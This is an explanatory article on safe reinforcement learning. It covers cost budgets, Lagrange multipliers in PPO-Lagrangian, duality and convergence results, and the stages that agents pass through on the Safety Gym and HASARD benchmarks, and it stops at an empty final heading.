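# How safe reinforcement learning agents trade reward against constraint costs during training

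## What does it mean to give a learning agent a cost budget?

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error under a safety constraint. A reward signal scores its progress at the task, and a second signal, the cost, counts its unsafe actions. The designer sets a limit on that count, called the cost budget. Training has to find behaviour that earns as much reward as possible without exceeding the budget.

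Most of this work takes place in simulation, where a robot that drives into a danger zone harms nobody, but the underlying concern is about real machines. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that launched a widely used set of test tasks, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random because it has learned nothing yet, and it could hit a person nearby.

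### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent receives an observation (for a robot, its sensor readings), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. A run of steps from a starting position to a stopping point is an episode, and the reward summed over an episode is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, defines the aim as selecting the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over chance in both the environment and the policy.

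The policy includes randomness on purpose. For a robot with continuous controls, the network typically outputs an average action, and training draws the actual action from a bell curve around it. Early on, the average carries no information about the task, so the robot moves more or less at random. Trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict is called exploration, and without it the agent cannot find out whether other actions would earn more reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length survey, describes the tension between actions that the agent already knows will earn reward and actions that may teach it something about later rewards.

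Policy-gradient methods learn from this experience by collecting a batch of episodes, then raising the probability of actions that turned out better than usual and lowering the probability of those that turned out worse. To make this comparison, the algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from a given state. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the policy's average return from the same state. Many safe reinforcement learning experiments use a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). It limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that gathered the data, which keeps a single misleading batch from undoing what the agent has learned.

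Because so much depends on chance, researchers repeat each experiment with several random seeds, numbers that fix the sequence of random draws. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different results, and Murphy warns that this variance makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. Experiments in this literature commonly use only three seeds.

### The constrained problem

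The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a threshold for each. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, proposed making this the standard formalism for the field. With a single cost, reward r and cost c at each step t, and a policy π, their problem reads:

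maximise J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ] ≤ d

Here d is the budget, and a policy is feasible if it satisfies the second line. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return, so a policy that exceeds the budget is excluded however much reward it earns.

The constraint limits the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. If d is 25, a policy that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode is feasible, and so is one that incurs no cost for nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. A designer who cares about the difference needs another kind of constraint, and the framework allows several. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, limits on the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes, and separate limits for every state. Their experiments use the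 plain average.

### Robots, hazards and the number 25

Safety Gym puts one of three simulated robots into a cluttered space. Point moves in a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so both turning and going straight require coordinating the two. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must first learn to walk.

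Each robot faces three tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever button lights up (Button), or push a box to a series of goal positions (Push). There are also things to avoid. Hazards are circles on the ground that a robot can drive through, and the only effect is a cost. Vases are small, fragile blocks that the robot must not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs a cost.

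Three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels make 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging, while the other 18 have constraints. Each environment's name combines its robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

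The original software depended on a component that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on a current version of the same physics simulator. They kept the three robots and three tasks and added others, including walking robots that earn reward for speed but must respect a speed constraint, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. The object counts below come from the project's task pages for *Goal*, *Button* and *Push*.

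| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 hazards; 1 vase without cost | 10 hazards, 10 vases |
| Button | 4 buttons, 4 hazards, 4 gremlins | 4 buttons, 8 hazards, 6 gremlins |
| Push | 2 hazards; 1 pillar without cost | 4 hazards, 4 pillars |

The robot can sense all of these. In Goal, for example, it has 16 range readings for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases. Safety-Gymnasium returns the reward and the cost of each step as two separate numbers, and the learning algorithm determines how the cost is used.

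The Goal task shows how reward and cost come into conflict. At every step the robot earns reward in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the goal. It also earns a bonus on arrival, and the goal then moves somewhere else. The distance rewards for one trip add up to the same total whichever route the robot takes, since it later regains any ground it loses on a detour. Driving around a hazard therefore doesn't reduce the reward for that trip, but it takes more time. Because the episode stops after 1,000 steps, a robot that cuts through the hazards reaches more goals and earns more reward.

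By default, Ray and colleagues set the cost of a step to 1 if the robot does anything unsafe in it and 0 otherwise. Clipping a vase therefore counts the same as standing in a hazard, and doing both at once still counts as 1. They use d = 25 throughout. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a feasible policy may be unsafe in up to 25 / 1,000 = 2.5% of them on average.

Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, exceeds that limit by amounts that vary widely between tasks. Ji and colleagues, who also used a limit of 25, measured PPO's cost at 1.93 times the limit in PointGoal1 (about 48 per episode) and 16.09 times in CarButton1 (about 400). Meeting the same budget therefore takes a modest correction in PointGoal1 but a complete change of behaviour in CarButton1.

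The budget of 25 for simulated hazards is a convention that makes papers comparable, and nothing about the hazards requires that number. Safety Gym supplies the cost signal and leaves the threshold to the system's designer. Ray and colleagues justify using a threshold on the grounds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, a level below which further reductions in cost bring no useful gain in safety. The budget marks that point. If it is in the right place, a policy with a cost of 5 is no better on safety than one with a cost of 24, and the one with the higher return is the better policy. An agent that stays far under budget may then be giving up reward for no benefit. But if the designer has set the budget too high, the same reasoning can be used to excuse real harm.

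### Why not simply fine the agent?

An older and simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises reward minus w times cost, where w is a fixed number, and any standard algorithm can do this. Ray and colleagues give two arguments against this method.

Their first argument is that nobody can work out the right w in advance. No formula that a designer could check before training converts a requirement such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" into a penalty. If w is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, because keeping still scores better than attempting the task. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed beforehand and trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and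 paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. In the most common family of methods, that adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a more recent paper on deep learning in general, supports this argument and adds a small problem in which no penalty works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, about 0.52, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the constraint with a penalty changes the task to minimising cos x + w sin x. The minimum is then at x = π/2 for every w below 1, where sin x is 1 and far exceeds the limit, and at x = 0 for every w above 1, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its maximum of 1. At w = 1 the two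 extremes tie, so no value of w gives x = π/6.

It is less clear how far this carries over to learning agents, because a policy can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between x = 0 and x = π/2 would average 0.5 on both sin x and cos x, which is within the limit and better than the 0.87 of the best fixed choice. So with random policies a suitable penalty does exist, at w = 1. But at that weight every mixture of the two extremes scores the same, even one that always chooses the extreme that exceeds the limit, so the penalty does not steer training towards a mixture that meets the budget.

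The practical form of the argument seems stronger. Ramirez and colleagues describe training a network that had to be at least 50% sparse, meaning that at least half its parameters were zero. Searching for a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. On a small classification task with a target of 70% sparsity, they tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as the step size of an adaptive multiplier, 15 came within a percentage point. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, and neither experiment involves reinforcement learning. Still, searching for a penalty would be more burdensome in reinforcement learning. A single training run for Point or Car in the original Safety Gym experiments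 took 10 million steps, and outside a simulator each trial run would cause more accidents.

A penalty also makes the requirement hard to see. Anyone can check whether a robot stays under a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and notice if someone raises the limit to 40. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

The case for a budget depends on the designer requiring a specific level. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty when the quantity is a preference with no natural threshold, such as smoother motion or lower energy use. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or even diverge, and that the usual remedies add settings to tune.

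### Safe at the end, or safe all along

Ray and colleagues' second argument is about training itself. Even a penalty that produces a perfectly safe agent by the end doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves safely before then. If the agent learns in the real world, its unsafe actions during training can cause real harm.

A cost constraint does not by itself limit costs during training, because the inequality J_c(π) ≤ d applies to one policy and training produces hundreds. In Safety Gym, Point and Car agents update their policy every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, which gives roughly 330 policies in a run. The first acts at random, and the CMDP requires only that the policy the designer finally keeps be feasible. Ray and colleagues say that the framework defines which policies are acceptable but does not specify how to keep exploration within the limit or how to score an algorithm that fails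 to do so.

Two agents can therefore finish training equally safe even if one committed more unsafe acts along the way. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25 per episode, the budget limit, commits 250,000 unsafe acts. Suppose another agent incurs 100 per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 20 for the remaining 9,000. Its final policy is within the budget, but it has committed 280,000 unsafe acts. To capture this difference, Ray and colleagues record the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the total number of steps. A run that keeps to the budget on average has a rate of at most 0.025. The first agent's rate is 0.025 and the second's is 0.028.

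*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies judge algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out safety during training. It also notes that safety during training conflicts with exploration, since agents usually start with no knowledge of what is dangerous and have to explore to learn safe behaviour. This conflict is fundamental for PPO-type algorithms. They build no model of the environment and store no old experience to learn from, so, as Ray and colleagues point out, they must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

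## How does a Lagrange multiplier set the price of cost?

A policy-gradient algorithm maximises a single number, but a task with a cost limit involves both return and cost. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, combines them by subtracting λ units of reward from the return for each unit of cost.

### Turning a limit into a price

The method moves the constraint into the objective, which gives a function called the Lagrangian:

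L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

At λ = 0.1 and d = 25, a policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 60 is 35 over budget, which lowers its score to 20 − 0.1 × 35 = 16.5. A policy with a return of 12 and a cost of 10 is 15 under budget, which raises its score to 12 + 0.1 × 15 = 13.5. The Lagrangian ranks policies exactly as a fixed penalty would as long as λ stays the same, but λ changes during training.

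To see why a changing λ can enforce a limit, imagine an opponent who sees the policy, then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ for ever and drive L to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, raising λ would only increase its credit, so the opponent picks λ = 0 and L is simply the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which solves the original problem. Ray and colleagues write it as:

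max over π of ( min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) )

Training algorithms usually work in the opposite order. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, present an algorithm called RCPO that starts from the reversed form:

min over λ ≥ 0 of ( max over π of L(π, λ) )

The dual problem first fixes the multiplier λ and then finds the best policy for it. If D(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ, the goal is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). This search is manageable because D is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and with one constraint there is only one number to adjust.

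The slope of D comes from the envelope theorem, a result in mathematical economics that Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, used to analyse learning of this kind. When λ rises slightly, D changes at the rate d − J_c(π), where π is the best policy at the current price. The best policy shifts too, but π was already at a maximum, so a small shift has no first-order effect on D. Moving λ downhill on D therefore means:

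λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. A negative λ would reward the agent for being unsafe, so the update takes the maximum with zero. Papers such as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) commonly call this the gradient-ascent update because λ rises with the violation.

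### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined this update with PPO to get PPO-Lagrangian. The steps below follow the general procedure in Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). Suppose λ is 0.10, η is 0.002 and the budget is 25.

1. The current policy controls the robot for 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the program records the reward and cost of each step.
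2. The average cost of those episodes is 60, which serves as the estimate of J_c.
3. The multiplier rises to 0.10 + 0.002 × (60 − 25) = 0.17.
4. A reward critic and a cost critic supply two advantages for each action, A_r for return and A_c for cost. The program combines them into A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
5. PPO updates the policy with A in place of the reward advantage, and the new policy collects fresh episodes.

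An action that cuts across a hazard might have a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 4. With the old multiplier of 0.10, its combined advantage would have been (0.5 − 0.4) / 1.10 = 0.09, so PPO would have made the action more likely. With the new multiplier of 0.17, it is (0.5 − 0.68) / 1.17 = −0.15, so PPO makes the action less likely.

Dividing each combined advantage by 1 + λ controls the size of the update without changing the advantage's sign. Stooke and colleagues explain that a large λ can otherwise change the network's parameters too much and destabilise learning. After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 0.16 they are 0.86 and 0.14, and at λ = 4 they are 0.2 and 0.8.

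Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because they expect λ to change quickly. RCPO trains a single critic on the penalised reward, r − λc, which is simpler, but the critic's estimates go out of date whenever λ changes.

A subtler mismatch is that critics usually discount the future, giving less weight to later events, whereas the budget applies to a plain count over the episode. Tessler and colleagues accept this mismatch in RCPO, which uses discounted cost to guide the policy but updates λ from the constraint the designer set. If the two disagree, λ keeps rising until the policy meets the designer's constraint, provided that lowering the discounted cost eventually lowers the undiscounted cost too.

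The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the right λ is also ten times larger, and a step size that worked before is now too small.

### Two routes and a budget of 25

A small example shows how the update behaves. A robot can take a fast route through some hazards or a slow route around them.

| Route | Return | Cost | Lagrangian at price λ |
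|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 60 | 20 − 35λ |
| Slow | 12 | 10 | 12 + 15λ |

The fast route exceeds the budget of 25, and the slow route leaves 15 units unused. The best policy chooses between them at random before each episode. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 10 + 50p, which reaches 25 at p = 0.3. Its expected return is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 12 = 14.4.

The two routes score the same when 20 − 35λ = 12 + 15λ, which gives the optimal multiplier, λ* = 0.16. This is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget, for a small increase. Raising d from 25 to 26 would let the robot take the fast route 32% of the time and earn a reward of 14.56, which is 0.16 more than with the original budget.

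Now let λ start at 0 with η = 0.002. Suppose that the agent finds the best policy for the new price after every update, and takes the slow route if the two tie. At λ = 0 the fast route is best, and its cost of 60 raises λ by 0.002 × 35 = 0.07. The second and third policies are also fast, which brings λ to 0.21. The slow route is now best, and each slow policy lowers λ by 0.002 × 15 = 0.03. From the third policy onwards, training repeats these ten steps:

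| λ | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | fast | slow | slow | fast | slow | slow | slow | fast | slow | slow |
| Cost | 60 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Three in ten policies are fast, so the average cost and return over the cycle are exactly 25 and 14.4, which match the optimum. But each individual policy either exceeds the budget by 35 or returns 2.4 less than the optimum, and stopping training means keeping one of these policies.

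A smaller step does not stop the agent from switching between the same two routes. With η = 0.0002, λ would stay within 0.007 of 0.16, but the agent would take longer to react at the start, with 23 fast policies instead of three before the first slow one.

In real training, unlike in this example, PPO changes the policy only a little at each update, so the policy passes through mixtures of the two routes, but it may still keep switching between them. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as it can in another region. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each step solves the task. They updated the policy gradually alongside the multipliers for 400,000 short runs, and the policy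 was still switching between extremes at the end. One multiplier passed the switching price at about run 382,000, but the policy did not change until about run 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the swings larger. Stooke and colleagues treat such oscillation as a control problem and add terms to the multiplier's update to damp it.

### Why a price can work at all

In the two-route example, D(λ) is the larger of 20 − 35λ and 12 + 15λ. Its minimum is 14.4, at λ = 0.16, which equals the return of the best feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible return, so here it is zero. If the robot could not randomise, the best feasible policy would be the slow route, with a return of 12. The gap would then be 2.4, because no feasible policy could reach 14.4.

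*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, if the agent may use any randomised policy. The proof requires that rewards and costs are bounded, and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). Slater's condition excludes a budget of zero, for example, since cost cannot go below zero.

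Because return is a complicated function of the policy, the proof works instead with each policy's occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these discounted frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy earns a return of 20 at cost 60 and another earns 12 at cost 10, some policy achieves each point on the straight line between them. The return-cost frontier therefore has none of the dents that would create a gap.

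Neural networks weaken the theorem a little. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They also acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its spread. A bell curve around one steering angle cannot represent a policy that steers left 30% of the time and right 70%, and its mean may point straight at the hazard.

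The paper's own experiment was much simpler. An agent on a grid could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and the constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the program computed the exact best policy after each change of λ, the gap effectively vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge.

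Researchers disagree about whether a zero gap lets a designer solve the constrained problem by training with λ fixed at λ*. Spoor and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call this the "scalarization fallacy", and the two-route example supports them. At λ = 0.16 the routes tie, as the two extremes did in the cosine problem, so λ alone does not determine the best mix. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy maximises L at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. They expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary problem without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, so if the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, at least two policies must tie at λ*.

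It is less clear how often this matters for simulated robots. A robot that can pass hazards at any distance has many possible policies between very risky and very cautious. If each small increase in λ makes it keep slightly further away, λ* may well pick out a single policy, in which case the equivalence holds.

### Convergence when the price moves slowly

A zero duality gap means that the right value of λ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the updates will find it or that the policy will converge. The classic proofs of convergence require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has almost finished adapting to each value of λ before the next update. Borkar proved such a result for agents that store their policy in a look-up table and are evaluated on long-run average cost.

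Tessler and colleagues extended the argument to policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. If η₁ is the step size for λ and η₂ the step size for the policy, both must shrink over time in a particular way:

- The sum of each sequence of steps is infinite, so training can travel as far as it needs to.
- The sum of their squares is finite, so random errors average out.
- The ratio η₁ / η₂ goes to zero, so λ becomes ever slower relative to the policy.

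The theorem also requires every local minimum of cost to be feasible, meaning that an agent that tried only to reduce cost and got stuck would already be within the budget. This holds easily for a robot that has a torque constraint and can stop its motors, but it might not hold for a legged robot that has learned to lie down inside a hazard. Under these conditions and some standard technical ones, training converges with probability one to a fixed point that meets the budget, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that this point has the highest possible return.

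In practice, PPO-Lagrangian often doesn't meet these conditions. A constant η violates the second and third. Proofs that rely on two speeds also normally assume that the policy's resting point varies smoothly with λ, but in the two-route example it jumps. Spoor and colleagues state that automatic updates carry no guarantee about the cost limit.

The experiments with RCPO support this more modest view. Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on average motor torque for six simulated robots. Three finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%, two just below it, and one far below it, at 15.2%. This is good control for a method with one adjustable multiplier, but it is looser than the theorem's guarantee.

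Even where the theorem applies, it describes only a limit. Training could take arbitrarily long to reach it, and the agent could exceed the budget any number of times on the way. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier makes this worse, since many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In the two-route example, with 30 episodes per policy, the first run of fast policies produces 3,150 units of cost above the budget at η = 0.002. Lowering η to 0.0002 raises this to 24,150.

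### Guarantees for the average policy

Other results limit the average violation over training without requiring λ to change slowly. Each update adds η times the current violation to λ, so λ is a running total of past violations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe it as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short. If λ has stayed below some ceiling after T policies, the average violation cannot exceed that ceiling divided by ηT. In the two-route example λ never exceeds 0.22, so the average cost is at most 110 / T above the budget, or 1.1 after 100 policies. This doesn't limit the violation of any single policy, because an excess of 35 can be offset by other policies whose costs are below the budget.

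One way to use such a result is to save every policy produced during training and pick among them at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that a single draw may violate the constraint badly. The severity of the second problem depends on when the policy is drawn. The two-route robot behaves exactly like the best 30:70 mix if it draws a new policy before every episode. But if an engineer draws once and installs the result, there is a 30% chance that the robot will run at a cost of 60 from then on.

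Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating λ after training. Their policy takes λ as an extra input, so the deployed agent changes its behaviour as λ changes. They prove that the agent's long-run average behaviour meets the constraints with probability one and that its reward is close to optimal. The agent still violates the constraints during some periods, so the method suits a requirement such as "visit each region a third of the time" better than a limit on collisions.

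### Guarantees for the last policy

Since 2023, several papers have proved that the last policy itself converges at a known rate. The main tool is regularisation, which adds a term to the objective so that each value of the multiplier has a single best policy. This term is often a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

The two-route example shows the effect. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best probability p of taking the fast route satisfies:

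ln( p / (1 − p) ) = (8 − 50λ) / τ

The policy now changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. With τ = 1 and the same η of 0.002, the first five policies have constraint costs of about 60, 59, 47, 22 and 25. Then λ settles near 0.177 and the policy takes the fast route 30% of the time, which is optimal. λ ends up above 0.16 because it must also offset the bonus, which pushes the robot towards an even split. If τ is below about 0.53, the policy again reacts too sharply to each change in λ, and the oscillation returns unless η is smaller.

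Ding and colleagues gave the first such result with a definite rate for methods that update the policy and λ at the same speed. One of their methods adds an entropy-like bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for λ. The other uses "optimistic" gradient steps and converges faster, at a rate that depends on the problem. If the designer tightens the budget slightly, both methods can ensure that the last policy does not violate the constraint.

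Lu and colleagues improved the convergence rates in October 2026. On a constrained problem with only two actions, they show that an established method, NPG-PD, oscillates while their regularised method converges. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the guarantee for NPG-PD applies to an average over training and assumes exact gradients. With one policy update per multiplier update and a good starting policy, the method of Lu and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations to bring the last policy within ε of the optimum, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. An earlier result under similarly mild assumptions needed 1/ε^10, so halving the error took about 1,000 times as many. Lu and colleagues also avoid the assumption, made in many previous proofs, that an episode could start in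 any state.

These rates apply to policies stored in tables or built from a fixed set of features, which differ greatly from a neural network that learns from 30 noisy episodes at a time. They also don't cover the earlier policies. In the regularised two-route run, the last policy is optimal, but the first three still incur constraint costs of 60, 59 and 47 per episode.

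## What stages does an agent pass through between random behaviour and a safe policy?

In 2025, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy released HASARD, a set of test tasks built on the video game Doom. They mapped where an agent went in these tasks at successive points in training and described four stages. The agent first wandered into walls, then grabbed every reward it could, then became too cautious, and finally learned to earn high reward within its cost budget.

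### Six tasks in a first-person game

Safety Gym's robots receive range readings for each kind of hazard. An agent in HASARD sees only the first-person picture a human player would see, so it has to learn what a hazard looks like before it can avoid one. HASARD has six tasks. The last column gives the benchmark's budgets, as listed in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

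| Task | Earns reward | Incurs cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health vials | Picking up decoy items | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Eliminating enemies | Killing neutral units | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Detonating barrels | Harming neutral units | 5 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Walking on lava | 50 |
| Armament Burden | Delivering items | Exceeding the carrying load | 50 |
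| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Taking fall damage | 50 |

Each task has three levels, and the higher levels add new mechanics. In Level 3 of Remedy Rush, for example, the agent can see only during brief periods of light unless it finds night-vision goggles.

The software records every position the agent visits over the latest 1,000 episodes and draws the totals as a heatmap on a plan of the level. Placing a series of these maps beside the reward and cost curves shows how the agent was moving when each curve rose or fell.

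### Four stages in Remedy Rush

The agent in the four-stage account was trained with PPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian that sets λ from the current excess over the budget, the excess accumulated so far, and the speed at which cost is rising. Tomilin and colleagues describe the agent's movement, reward and cost, but the last column below is a deduction from how PPO-PID works.

| Stage | Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Multiplier |
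|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | Moves at random and runs into walls | Low | Low | Near zero |
| Greedy | Collects whatever it can reach | High | Over budget | Rising |
| Cautious | Moves little or not at all | Low | Well under budget | High, then falling |
| Refined | Collects vials and avoids most decoys | High | Close to or within budget | Fairly steady |

At first the agent moves at random, hits walls, and seldom reaches an item of either kind. As long as its cost stays under 5, λ remains near zero and training works as it does in ordinary PPO.

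After picking up a few vials by chance, the agent soon learns to move around and collect things. Telling vials from decoys is harder, and with λ near zero the agent gains nothing by learning to do it. If λ stayed near zero, the agent would end up like ordinary PPO, for which Yu and colleagues report a final Level 1 reward of 50.8 and a cost of 52.4, about ten times the budget.

PPO-PID starts penalizing cost well before training ends, so the greedy policy stops being worthwhile. In one extreme case, described in the notes to a series of heatmaps on HASARD's project page, PPO-PID "stops moving entirely to avoid penalties" after reaching a policy with high reward and high cost.

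### Why stop moving instead of skipping the decoys?

The final scores in Level 1 suggest an answer. PPO-PID finished with a reward of 38.2 and a cost of 4.9, according to Yu and colleagues. An agent that stands still earns roughly nothing and incurs roughly no cost. Subtracting λ times cost from reward gives each policy's score at a given price:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 10 |
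|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.8 | 52.4 | 45.6 | −54.0 | −473.2 |
| Refined | 38.2 | 4.9 | 37.7 | 28.4 | −10.8 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy policy scores below zero once λ exceeds about 0.97, whereas the refined policy stays above zero until λ reaches about 7.8. Between those prices, the right response is to keep collecting and leave the decoys alone. But an agent that cannot yet tell the items apart doesn't have that option. It can only collect more of everything or less of everything, and less is better. So it may stop moving at a price that would still leave a more skilled agent plenty to gain. (The training software may rescale rewards, so these prices illustrate the logic and are not estimates of the actual λ.)

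Work on reinforcement learning without cost limits gives some reason to expect such a blunt reaction. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traced which recorded experiences most strengthened a particular action at different times in training. Early on, the most influential experiences were those that linked the action to a good outcome, largely regardless of the state. Later, they came from situations similar to the one the agent faced. If penalties work in the same way, an agent may learn that moving forward leads to penalties before it learns that one kind of item does.

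*Safety Modulation* (2025) points out that the cost critic may predict future costs poorly at the start of training, which can lead to excessive penalties. It also warns that an agent may settle in a safe region before it has explored enough to learn the task. Its method deliberately allows more risk early on by starting with a looser cost budget and tightening it linearly over a fixed number of training epochs. For example, a budget that starts at 10 and ends at 5 would be 7.5 halfway through.

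An agent that has stopped moving is far below its budget, so λ starts to fall and collecting items becomes worthwhile again. Recovery may take a while, because a nearly motionless agent meets few items of either kind. The randomness in its actions still produces some encounters, and the cost critic can learn from these which items to avoid.

Most of the reward in the refined stage must come from skill that the agent lacked when the penalty first took effect. If the agent met its budget by playing greedily in some episodes and standing still in the rest, it could play greedily in only 5 / 52.4 = 9.5% of episodes, for an average reward of about 4.8. PPO-PID's average reward is 38.2, eight times as much.

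### Low cost without skill

The wandering agent and the cautious agent both have low costs and low rewards, and their heatmaps look alike if neither moves much. But the wandering agent has not learned how to reach the items, whereas the cautious agent learned this earlier and now avoids them because λ is high. A cost curve that starts below the budget is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned anything about safety.

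Some agents never get past the stage of avoiding costs by doing nothing. In the results that Yu and colleagues compiled, PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, finished Level 2 of Remedy Rush with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03, while PPO-PID had a reward of 32.9 and a cost of 5.15. If agents were judged only on whether their average cost stayed within the budget of 5, PPOCost would pass by doing nothing, and PPO-PID, which can do the task, would narrowly fail.

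The available controls also affect what an agent learns. HASARD's full set of controls has 14 discrete and two continuous actions, and the simplified set keeps only the discrete actions that a task needs. According to the project page, PPO-Lagrangian reliably meets the budgets with the full set but earns less reward than with the simplified one. The extra controls allow more efficient play, so the agent earns less because it has learned to stay within its budget but hasn't learned to use those controls.

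An unskilled agent can also incur high costs if unsafe behaviour takes little skill. In Level 3 of Armament Burden, ordinary PPO finished with a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 118, while human players averaged 9.0 and 31.4. An agent can presumably pick up more than it is allowed to carry long before it learns to deliver anything. By contrast, in the speed-limited walking tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a robot that cannot yet walk has little chance of breaking the speed limit, so costs are likely to be low early in training.

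### Other routes through training

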